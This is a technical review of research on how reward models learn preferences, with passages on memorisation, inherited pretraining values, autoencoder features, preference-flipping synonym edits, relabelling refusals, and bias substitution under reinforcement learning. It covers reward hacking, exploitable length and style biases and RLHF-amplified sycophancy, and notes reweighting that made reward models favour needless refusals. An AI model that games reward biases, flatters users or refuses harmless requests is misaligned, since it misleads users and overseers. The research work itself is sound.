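In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 language models wrote each response. The reward models were not given this information, but they could infer it from style. Their average scores ranked the 21 models much as people's scores did. When a less popular model had written the chosen response, the reward models did somewhat worse on training pairs and much worse on new ones. They had apparently learned to recognise the popular models' writing, then memorised the exceptions.

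Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as a shortcut, but popular models may also write better answers. None of the 84 properties measures whether a response is correct, so any effect of correctness would show up as an effect of which model wrote the response. To separate the two effects, one could have a single model rewrite all the responses in its own style and check whether the reward model still prefers the same ones.

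In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on new pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. Almost all had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these annotators and the others in their English or their topics, and concluded that the models had memorised the recruitment wave. However, education and wave coincide so closely that the data can hardly separate their effects. A simpler explanation is that these annotators, about one in seven, had different preferences from the rest. A description of the pooled labels would probably miss this difference too.

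### Length and compliance on unfamiliar pairs

The reward models relied more heavily on some traits when scoring new pairs than when scoring pairs from training. Length and complexity are the clearest examples. When people chose the longer and more complex response, the models could usually predict that choice without training on the pair, but they often had to memorise choices of the simpler response. Similarly, they readily predicted that people would choose a response that did what the user asked, but had to memorise the cases in which people chose a refusal.

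An autoencoder like WIMHF's produced similar results for PRISM. The pairs that the models could predict only after training on them tended to have short chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, and it makes reward models easier to exploit. But any imperfect predictor would show some of it. If people choose the longer response 60% of the time and nothing in the text indicates when they won't, the best possible model still favours the longer one every time. It can get the other 40% right only by memorising them. Overgeneralisation is a flaw in the model only where the exceptions were predictable, for example because the user had asked for a one-word answer. The study doesn't measure how often they were predictable.

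Verhoeven and colleagues also had trouble reproducing WIMHF's features for these two datasets, whichever embedding model and settings they tried. Many features overlapped so much that their descriptions were nearly identical. The researchers got more distinct features only when they also trained the autoencoder to predict how well the reward models had learned each pair. Their replication was inexact because they included the prompt in the embedding and left out the non-English part of Community Alignment. Still, anyone relying on a list of WIMHF features should check that the same features appear after such changes.

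### Scoring every one-word answer

Rewriting experiments can test only the traits that someone proposes, but when answers are very short, researchers can test every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

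Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma put variants of "love" at the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked items were mostly violent words and slurs, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

The researchers also had the models rank about 7,500 things and concepts from a website where volunteers vote on which of two ranks higher. On average, two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time (a Kendall's tau rank correlation of 0.55), and a reward model agreed with the volunteers about 65% of the time (0.29). Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first, so developers can't assume that reward models with similar aims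 and similar benchmark scores are interchangeable.

Some low scores are troubling. The volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, and the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of minority groups appear disproportionately in rejected, unsafe responses, so reward models learn to penalise the names themselves. This is plausible, and anyone with access to the training data could test it by counting how often responses that mention each group are preferred. The low scores alone can't confirm it, because a reward model's scores can reflect preferences that aren't in its training data.

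### Values from before preference training

The 2025 results suggested that the starting model may matter, but with only ten reward models, its effect was hard to separate from that of other differences between them. For example, all three of the largest models started from Gemma. Once the analysis accounted for developer, size and benchmark rank, the effect of the starting model was only borderline significant.

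In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into *agency* (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and *communion* (relationships, such as "love" and "family"). Across 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, reward models built on Llama favoured agency more than those built on Gemma, which favoured communion. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

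To rule out the preference data as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They trained some on 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection. With the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Both versions had the same labels, so the labels can't explain the remaining gap.

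The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. To measure it, Christian and colleagues used the idea behind DPO, that one can treat the difference between two language models as a reward. If $p$ is Gemma's probability for a word and $q$ is Llama's, then $\log q - \log p$ is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, up to scaling and a constant. Very rare tokens can get extreme values on this measure, so the researchers weighted it by how often the two models use the word:

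$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

If Gemma answers "freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40%, the score is the average probability (0.25) times the log ratio (ln 4, or about 1.4), which is about 0.35. A meaningless token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a larger log ratio, about 6.9, but its score is practically zero. On this measure, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes.

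The difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models shrank with more preference data and had mostly disappeared at about 100,000 pairs. A third model, Qwen, still differed from both with that much data. Another developer's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the starting model's abilities.

One-word answers to grand questions are unlike nearly everything in a preference dataset, so the labels do little to shape how a reward model scores them. The test is therefore good at exposing inherited preferences, but it may exaggerate how much they matter for ordinary answers of several paragraphs. In the 2025 study, a search for high-scoring longer answers found similar patterns, though the researchers didn't test this formally.

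### Reading the features inside a reward model

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to study a reward model, because they can break its internal activity into features that people can name. An early paper, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023; NeurIPS 2024), studied language models already trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained autoencoders on the five layers that had changed most, used the features to estimate the feedback the model had learned, and compared those estimates with the true feedback. Later work applied autoencoders to reward models themselves.

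The arithmetic is simple if the autoencoder reads the layer from which the model computes its score. Suppose it rewrites that layer's activity as a sum of features, each with a strength $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$, plus a constant and an error $\varepsilon$. The reward is the product of this activity with a fixed vector $w$, so

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot \varepsilon + \text{constant}.$$

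One unit of feature $i$ adds $w \cdot d_i$ to the score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, calculates this product for every feature without running the model again. Because of the error term, the features never account for the whole reward.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make the features part of the reward model, so there is no error term. Their model, SARM, works like this:

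1. They train an autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it reads about a billion tokens of web text.
2. They discard the layers above and attach the autoencoder's first half, which turns activity into features, with its weights frozen.
3. They train the remaining layers and one weight per feature on Skywork preference pairs. The reward is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight.
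4. GPT-4o reads texts that activate a feature and describes it.

A feature for calculations and programming got a positive weight, and a feature for harmful actions and advice got a negative weight. Some feature names describe their texts only loosely. The texts that activate "ethical considerations" include the stock phrase "feel free to ask", and those that activate "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally. The design doesn't seem to make the model less accurate. The version with 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 71.8 for a standard reward model nearly twice the size trained on Skywork data.

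These features answer a different question from WIMHF's:

| | WIMHF | SARM (from Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the features | differences between paired responses | a language model's activity on web text |
| Number of features | 32 | about 65,000 |
| Active at once | about 4 per pair | 192 per response |
| What a weight measures | how a trait relates to annotators' choices | how much a feature adds to the score |

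SARM's list of features therefore mostly shows which concepts the language model had before it saw any preference data. This is clearer still in *SparseRM* (2025), which builds a preference model from the existing features of a Gemma model. The researchers could look up descriptions of these features, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks", in a public catalogue.

Only the weights can carry information about the labels, and the labels can't set the weight of a feature that is equally strong in both responses of every training pair. A description of the dataset would correctly omit that feature, but the reward model would still apply whatever weight it started with. SARM's weights are also hard to trace back to the dataset because preference training changes the layers below the autoencoder, so a feature may not keep exactly its original meaning.

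### Preferences that no trait describes

Some of what reward models learn may not correspond to any trait people could name. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a search for small edits that reverse a reward model's choice. GPT-4o repeatedly replaced the most influential words in both responses with synonyms until the preference flipped. In one example, a user says they feel better when drunk. The reward model at first preferred the reply that suggested breathing exercises, but after light rewording it preferred the one expressing happiness that the user enjoyed drinking. In another test, the researchers added a sentence to the worse response calling it helpful and safe, and added a warning to the better one.

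For synonym edits to HH-RLHF pairs, a classifier trained to tell edited pairs from unedited ones was right only 51% to 56% of the time when it used the reward model's raw activations, but 92% to 95% when it used sparse autoencoder features. The improvement is large, but the classifier may have just learned to recognise GPT-4o's choice of synonyms. A better test would compare edits that flipped the preference with edits that didn't.

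Attempts to repair the preferences also suggest that the features that reveal an edit are probably not the main reason the preference flipped. Suppressing the features that rose most in edited text restored the right choice in only 26% to 44% of the synonym cases, and it reversed 8% to 23% of the choices on unedited pairs. Suppression may work better for a clearly defined trait such as formatting. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses formatting features, which it finds by comparing versions of a response in different formats.

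### Where labels and reward model disagree

A reward model can fail to learn a preference that is present in the labels. Suppose the longer response wins 65% of the time on 98% of prompts, but the other 2% ask for a one-word answer, and there the shorter response wins 80% of the time. A model that always favours length is right in 64.1% of cases, and one that also learns the exception is right in 65.3%. Because the gain is only 1.2 percentage points, the model may never learn the exception, or it may memorise the individual pairs, as Verhoeven's models did with short answers in PRISM. Someone who probed only the reward model would conclude that annotators always prefer longer responses.

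A reward model can also exaggerate a preference, as the WebGPT reward model did with length. A fair test for exaggeration compares annotators' choices with the model's probabilities, not with how often it scores each response higher. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time, and a reward model gives it a bonus of 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this bonus corresponds to a probability of 60%, so the model matches the data, even though it scores the longer response higher every time if nothing else differs. Reinforcement learning can still turn that small, accurate bonus into a strong tendency to write long answers, because a chatbot earns the bonus with each one.

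A reward model can have preferences that didn't come from the annotators' labels. The Llama and Gemma models trained on the same Skywork pairs still differed on agency and communion, so at least one of them must have such a preference.

A developer could look for the first two problems by running a description method twice on the same held-out pairs, once with the annotators' labels and once with the reward model's probabilities. Finding a preference about something that never varies in those pairs would require new text, such as rewritten responses or one-word answers. Training a second reward model on the same data, but from a different starting model, would then help trace a preference to its source. If only one of the two reward models has the preference, the labels alone can't explain it. If both have it, the labels are a more likely source, but the two starting models may have picked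 up the same preference from similar web text.

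## Changing the data and retraining

Another way to trace a model's preference to its data is to edit the data and retrain. If a description correctly identifies what a dataset rewards, changing the pairs it applies to should change the retrained model in a predictable way. This test is the closest to how developers use descriptions, because they usually want one in order to fix something.

### Flipping the labels on refusals

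Movva and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena, where they had found with WIMHF that visitors tend to vote against refusals. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was most active. They then trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the best of four responses.

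The reward model trained on the original votes picked the right response to only 8.9% of the safety prompts. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had learned from the votes to prefer unsafe responses. Flipping 1,000 labels raised its accuracy on these prompts to 46.2%. Accuracy on everything else, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error. The two Arena releases in the study contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so the flipped pairs were probably at most a few percent of the data.

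Such a large change is strong evidence that the feature finds pairs that matter for safety, but weaker evidence that its name is right. Swapping the labels reverses every difference between the two responses, so if the refusals are also shorter or more cautious, the swap pushes the reward model towards short and cautious responses too. A simple search for phrases like "I can't assist" might also have found many of the same pairs. Swapping the labels on the pairs from that search instead would show how much WIMHF adds when someone already suspects that refusals are the problem.

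The researchers also stopped at the reward model and didn't train a language model on the result, so we don't know whether a chatbot would refuse more harmful requests, or whether it would start refusing harmless ones as well. Visitors had chosen the response that complied, and the researchers replaced those choices with their own judgement that the model should have refused. Most developers would probably agree with them about the examples in the paper, but the higher score measures agreement with the benchmark's definition of safety, and can't show that the edited data describe the visitors' preferences any better.

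### The same edit applied to a ranking

Movva and colleagues recalculated the Elo ratings of Arena's models with the same 1,000 labels flipped, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The newer models near the top tended to lose points, which suggests they refuse less often.

A gain of 112 points raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 66%. If the other ratings had stayed the same, about one in six of Claude's comparisons would have had to change from a loss to a win. Some of the gain must come from its rivals' ratings falling, but the effect is still large for so few edits.

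It's hard to say what the new ranking measures, since it combines the visitors' opinions on most prompts with the researchers' opinion on a few. Dropping the 1,000 comparisons would leave a ranking based only on real votes.

### Letting annotators differ

Movva and colleagues also used WIMHF's features to adapt predictions to individual annotators. They first had to find out which preferences vary between people. For Community Alignment, they let each annotator $a$ have a personal weight on feature $j$,

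$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j,\ \tau_j^2),$$

where $\beta_j$ is the average weight and $\tau_j$ measures how much people differ. By far the most divisive feature was prose instead of lists, with an average of −0.37 and a $\tau_j$ of 0.42. The next largest $\tau_j$ was 0.22. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, although the dataset as a whole is strongly against it.

They then personalised only this one weight. They got the starting weights from a regression on the less active annotators. For each more active annotator, they adjusted the weight on prose using 1 to 16 conversations and tested the result on that person's other conversations. The AUC rose by up to 1.1%. A large gain wasn't possible, because the feature is active in only about 16% of pairs. When they had only a few conversations to learn from, it helped to choose those in which the responses differed most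 in layout.

Unlike the relabelling, this adjustment follows the annotators' own choices. The improvement on new conversations is evidence that people have stable tastes in layout and that the feature detects them. Because the features are named, a developer can also adapt layout to each user and leave political features unchanged.

### Adding a suspected trait to rejected responses

He and colleagues create new training pairs to correct a reward model for six suspected biases, including biases toward padding and prestigious-sounding language. They take an ordinary preference pair, keep the chosen response, and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add a trait the model may favor. For example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". They discard rewrites that lack the trait or are better than the chosen response, and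 train the reward model further on the rest. A model that scores prestigious language highly will get pairs like this one wrong until it learns to give that language less weight.

Further training of any kind might help, so they compared this with training on the same number of ordinary pairs. The first two benchmarks in the table test resistance to superficial traits, and JudgeBench tests general judgement.

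| Reward model | Further training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | none | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | edited pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | none | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | edited pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | none | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
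| | ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | edited pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The edited pairs gave the best results on both bias benchmarks for all three models and had little effect on general judgement. But on RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. The edited pairs added two to five points on the bias benchmarks for the first two models and almost nothing for Skywork.

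The pattern of gains also doesn't match the list of biases very well. The edited pairs did no better than ordinary ones in RewardHackBench's style category for any of the three models, although one would expect pairs about padding and prestigious language to help most there. The edited pairs did better on flattery, where ordinary pairs had made all three models worse.

The reward models may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting, because GPT-4o had edited every rejected response and none of the chosen ones. Having GPT-4o rewrite some rejected responses without adding a trait would test this.

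### Changing how much each pair counts

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) change how much each pair counts in training. They start from a benchmark and don't need a list of traits.

The RM-Bench benchmark has correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in hard ones. A reward model trained from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs was right in 88% of the easy comparisons, 71% of the normal ones and 42% of the hard ones, so style often outweighed correctness for this model.

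For every training pair, they estimate how a little more weight on it would change the model's loss on each kind of comparison. To do this, they sample many slightly altered versions of the trained model. If versions with a lower loss on a certain pair also tend to have a lower loss on the hard comparisons, more weight on that pair should help with hard comparisons. They collect these estimates in a matrix $\hat\chi$ and set the weight of pair $j$ to

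$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu)_j.$$

Here $d\mu$ is the desired change in the three losses, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The pseudo-inverse $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest change in weights that should produce $d\mu$. Their main target was $(2, -1, -2)$, a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower one on normal and hard ones. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the labels.

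After retraining, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 42% to 57%, and accuracy on the easy ones fell from 88% to 74%. This is roughly what should happen when a model relies less on style, since style had been helping with the easy comparisons. Accuracy on the normal comparisons, where style can't help, fell by 1.5 points, so the model became less biased but no better at recognising correct answers.

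The reweighting also lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons from 96% to 52% for harmless requests that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was training pairs in which the rejected response is a brief refusal and the chosen one is at least twice as long. They found 2,112 such pairs. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% had swapped labels. The correction for length had nearly removed the evidence against needless refusals. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on hard comparisons remained.

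This tests a description more directly than flipping refusals on Arena does, because the researchers named a kind of pair, predicted its effect, changed only those pairs and averaged the result over five training runs. People came up with the description here, but a description method could have supplied it.

Most of the reweighting has no such simple description. Differences in length account for only about 5% of the variation in the weights, and the other measured surface traits for even less. Reweighting by length alone worked far worse. A second target, with separate losses for five kinds of prompt, mostly avoided the collapse on harmless requests and still raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 10 points. Its weights had almost no correlation with length.

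The weights also depend on the model. Weights computed for the 9B model raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 16 points for Gemma 2 2B and 14 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The language model a reward model starts from therefore seems to partly determine what it learns from a pair, and the same edit to a dataset may fix one model but hardly affect another.

The results on RM-Bench make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers used losses on that benchmark to compute the weights. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the main target and 4.3 with the second. The method also needs a lot of compute, with the estimates alone taking about 2,000 GPU-hours. SteerRM needs no retraining and has raised another reward model's accuracy on the hard comparisons by up to 13 points.

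### Training the language model too

None of these experiments trains a language model on the edited data, but *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) takes this step. Like WIMHF, it describes a dataset with sparse autoencoder features, but it also studies how to stop a language model from learning an unwanted trait.

They tested their remedies by planting five traits, including formality and overconfidence, in Llama-3.1-8B's training data. For each trait, they rewrote 5% of the responses the model learns to imitate. For 5% of the prompts, they also added DPO pairs in which the chosen response had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. This was enough to teach the model each trait.

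They then repeated the preference training with four remedies. One left out the words that express the trait, and another subtracted a score for the trait from the reward. The other two brought the trait out during training, either with a prompt requesting it, which the researchers removed afterwards, or by steering the model's internal activity. This makes the model less likely to learn the trait as a general habit. The remedies substantially reduced the planted traits, although leaving out words was less reliable for diffuse traits.

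This experiment tests the remedies more than the descriptions, because Bhalla and colleagues knew which traits they had planted. Their plots of the results also cover only the planted trait, so they wouldn't show an increase in another unwanted trait.

### When correcting one trait strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such increases are a general problem with correcting traits one at a time. Unwanted traits tend to correlate with one another and with quality. Reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot towards anything that raises the reward, so if one trait no longer does, training may push the chatbot harder towards another.

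A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that length and stated confidence follow bell curves in a model's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward is a weighted sum of the two. Training with the usual penalty for straying then shifts their averages by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\, w,$$

where $w$ contains the two weights, $\Sigma$ the covariances between the traits in the starting model's responses, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and a weight of 1 on each rewarded trait, the shifts are:

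| Correlation between the traits | Reward depends on | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | length and confidence | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | confidence only | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 | length and confidence | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| +0.5 | confidence only | +0.5 | +1.0 |

If shorter answers sound more confident, perhaps because they leave out hedges, removing the reward for length doubles the increase in confidence, because the push towards longer answers had been holding confidence down. If longer answers sound more confident, removing it makes confidence rise less. The corrected reward is the same in both cases, so scoring a fixed set of test responses can't show which will happen.

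Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which one corrected reward gets identical results on every possible test with a fixed set of responses. Training then improves the first model cleanly, improves the second but also changes another unwanted trait, changes such a trait in the third without any improvement, and overcorrects the fourth, lowering its quality. Even knowing the true quality of every test response wouldn't distinguish the four cases. The theorem shows that a benchmark can mislead in this way, but not how often it does.

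They also produced a practical example by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each level.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
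| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and sycophancy didn't change significantly.

It is less clear that the pressure moved from length to confidence, because stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may have left out reasoning that helped the model get the facts right, in which case the penalty was too strong. At the highest setting, cutting 34 tokens raised a response's score by 2.7, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a lead that large would win 94% of comparisons. Still, someone who tracked only length would have called the correction a success.

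Lamparth and colleagues then re-examined a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all the responses in AlpacaEval, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four leading models now scored shorter ones higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school maths problems, all five scored longer answers higher.

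They also surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that models' responses improved after the correction, but didn't measure enough other traits. This is only a lack of evidence, and many of those corrections may work well.

Some evidence suggests that substitution is avoidable. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) correct several traits at once by editing the last layer of a reward model, without changing the data. They trained two small language models with the original reward and, separately, with the edited one. Answers from one of them, Qwen3-4B, grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward but only to 285 with the edited one. With the edited reward, both models also became less sycophantic than before training, and an LLM judge rated their answers as good as or better than those from the original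 reward. But the main results for the trained models don't include confidence or factual accuracy, which were the problems in Lamparth's experiment.

### Acting on a list of traits

The traits that a description method lists overlap, so flipping labels to change one trait also changes the data's preferences on others. This complicates working through the list one trait at a time, for example refusals, then sustainability, then formatting. WIMHF found a separate preference on Chatbot Arena against cautious, noncommittal framing, with a win-rate change of −21 points. Refusals are usually cautious too, so flipping the labels on 1,000 of them probably also weakens the preference against caution, and a reward model might then give higher scores to cautious answers to innocent questions.

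Developers can check for some of this before training, with little computation. WIMHF's features don't depend on the labels, so after an edit developers only have to refit the regressions to see how the other win-rate changes have moved. A weighted version of this check that included refusals among the traits would probably have revealed the problem with Wang and colleagues' weights before they retrained.

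It wouldn't catch everything, because a chatbot's own responses will differ from those in the dataset. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train two or more different starting models, or at least to select from their responses, and then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They prove that comparing the responses produced with and without the correction is enough to detect substitution, but only for the traits someone measures. A description method such as VibeCheck could help find the others by comparing a chatbot trained with the correction to one trained without it.

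## Length, flattery and confidence: what each kind of evidence shows

Researchers have studied length, flattery and confidence using every kind of evidence covered so far, so these traits are a good test of what each kind can reveal. A program can measure length from the response alone, but recognising flattery also requires the user's message, and recognising overconfidence requires knowledge of the facts. Description methods have found length easily, flattery not at all, and confidence only partly.

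### Length

Findeis and colleagues used ICAI to study possible biases, testing the principle "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on three datasets. Where it applied, it matched the chosen response in 57.1% of Chatbot Arena pairs, 57.7% of PRISM pairs and 52.2% of AlpacaEval pairs. The opposite principle, "is more concise and structured", matched the chosen response 42.9%, 42.7% and 47.4% of the time. Each dataset's two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, which is further evidence that the judge only compared length. It apparently ignored the word "structured", even though numbered lists are associated with winning in all three datasets.

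ICAI's result is therefore close to an ordinary length audit, and it resembles the 56% to 63% that Singhal and colleagues got for other datasets by counting words. Counting takes less compute and is more exact. It could also clarify the AlpacaEval result, since 52.2% of about 520 pairs is within the range of chance, even though earlier work had found a preference for longer answers there and three of the six constitutions that ICAI produced from the original labels favoured verbose or redundant responses.

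The PRISM figure is a little surprising, because the dataset's creators had told the models to keep their answers short to prevent length bias. But two responses shortened this way can still differ in length. An extra sentence is probably also more likely to add something useful when answers are short.

WIMHF can't report length as a discovery because Movva and colleagues control for the difference in word count in every regression. The regressions also estimate an effect of length, but the published lists of features leave it out.

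Some features that sound like length still show an effect after the regression controls for word count. On Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" has a win-rate change of +29 points at equal word counts, and "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" has one of −10. Both figures are hard to interpret because a response with much more explanation is nearly always longer, so few pairs can show the effect of one without the other. With so few such pairs, the regression relies on the assumption that every extra word has the same effect. If the tenth sentence matters less to annotators than the second, the estimates for features like these include part of the effect of length.

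### Patterns written as code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses code, rather than an LLM judge, to decide what counts as "overly lengthy". A language model reads small batches of examples without their labels and writes each candidate pattern as a line of Python, such as one that returns "true" for responses of more than 300 words. A second model checks that the code matches its description. *UNMASK* then runs every line on the whole dataset and keeps a pattern only if it predicts the label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

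UNMASK was developed for text classifiers but was also run on the six subsets of RewardBench 2. In the Focus subset, which tests whether reward models recognise answers that stay on topic, 163 patterns passed. The strongest were having more than 300 words and more than three bullet points, and both were associated with rejection. Of the responses with more than 300 words, 82% were rejected.

The 82% rejection rate for long responses is not far above the benchmark's overall rate of about 75%, which arises because each prompt usually has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The rate for short responses is further from the overall rate. The paper gives an odds ratio of 6.39, meaning that the odds of rejection are 6.39 times as high for long responses as for short ones. Since the odds for long responses are 82 to 18, this implies that only about 42% of short responses were rejected.

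Ravuru and Srivastava present these patterns as known reward model biases that UNMASK recovered without being told to look for them. But the known bias favors long, heavily formatted answers, and in Focus those answers are the rejected ones, so a reward model with that bias would do badly on this subset. UNMASK's prompt also included a hint, giving "text length" as an example of a structural pattern. It included no such hint for the phrase "In summary,", which marked a rejected response 92% of the time.

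In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. Ravuru and Srivastava can't tell whether the subset has no surface patterns or only patterns that their code can't express. The second is plausible, because whether a 50-word answer is right depends on whether the user asked for 50 words or 20. A rule based on the response alone can't separate these cases, and flattery presents the same difficulty.

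### Why flattery is hard to find automatically

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. The definition excludes mistakes that the model would make anyway. For example, a chatbot that says Vikings wore horned helmets is sycophantic if it says so only to users who already believe it, but not if it tells everyone, even though the text of the response can be identical in both cases.

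WIMHF embeds only the responses, so it can't detect whether a response agrees with the user. For example, two users might ask whether Vikings wore horned helmets, one convinced that they did and the other that they didn't. Both see the same two responses, one saying yes and one saying no, and each picks the one that agrees with them. Subtracting the embeddings gives the same vector for both pairs. The feature "says that Vikings wore horned helmets" wins once and loses once, so its win-rate change is zero. In a dataset of such cases, annotators could reward agreement every time and WIMHF would find no preference.

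Movva and colleagues also tried embedding each response together with its prompt, which could capture agreement, but this barely improved their predictions. Agreement may have little influence on the choices, the embedding model may represent it poorly, or both. Audits have found that agreement has only a modest effect.

Some flattery is visible in the response itself, such as praise for a brilliant question. WIMHF could find a feature for praise if it varied enough between responses. However, none of the 160 named features in the seven datasets is about praising the user or agreeing with them. These come closest:

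- "Expresses affirmation/well-wishing" in HH-RLHF has a win-rate change of 0.
- Answering "without redirecting, deferring, or challenging the premise" on Reddit has one of +1.
- "Gives cautionary & corrective advice", also on Reddit, has one of 0.

Movva and colleagues describe the critical stance that Reddit users favour as anti-sycophantic, but the trait measures negativity, which is only loosely related to disagreement with the user. A critical response can agree with the user, for instance when someone complains about their landlord and the response criticises the landlord too.

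ICAI should have a better chance of detecting agreement with the user, because a language model that reads a whole conversation can notice when a response gives in. Yet none of the 19 principles in the published bias study concerns agreement. Findeis and colleagues picked these by hand from 400 candidates, so one of the rejected candidates might concern it. Their constitutions for the helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF often mention a helpful tone and user engagement, but a response can have both without agreeing with the user. UNMASK's lists don't include agreement either. Ravuru and Srivastava connect the apologetic refusals they found to earlier work on sycophancy, but apologising for a refusal is different from agreeing with the user.

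None of these three methods has found a preference for agreement. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the methods seem to have missed a preference that annotators expressed. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge read the user's claims, one response was more validating than the other in at least about half of the pairs, and annotators preferred the more validating response 59% of the time.

### What an audit of flattery can and can't settle

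An audit can detect a preference for agreement by testing for it directly, but agreeing responses may win only because the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many such cases rewards agreement for the right reason but may still teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. Both the audit and the trained model can therefore show a preference for agreement that the annotators never had.

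"Flattery" also covers several traits. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSYS-Chat-1M. On average, the preferred responses had more emotional validation and more indirect language, but the two groups did not differ in how indirect their suggested actions were or in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem. Emotional validation is often visible in a response's wording, so a response-only method could perhaps find it in a dataset with enough requests for advice. Acceptance of the user's framing is harder to see without the user's message. The comparison apparently didn't control for length, and longer responses have more room for sympathy.

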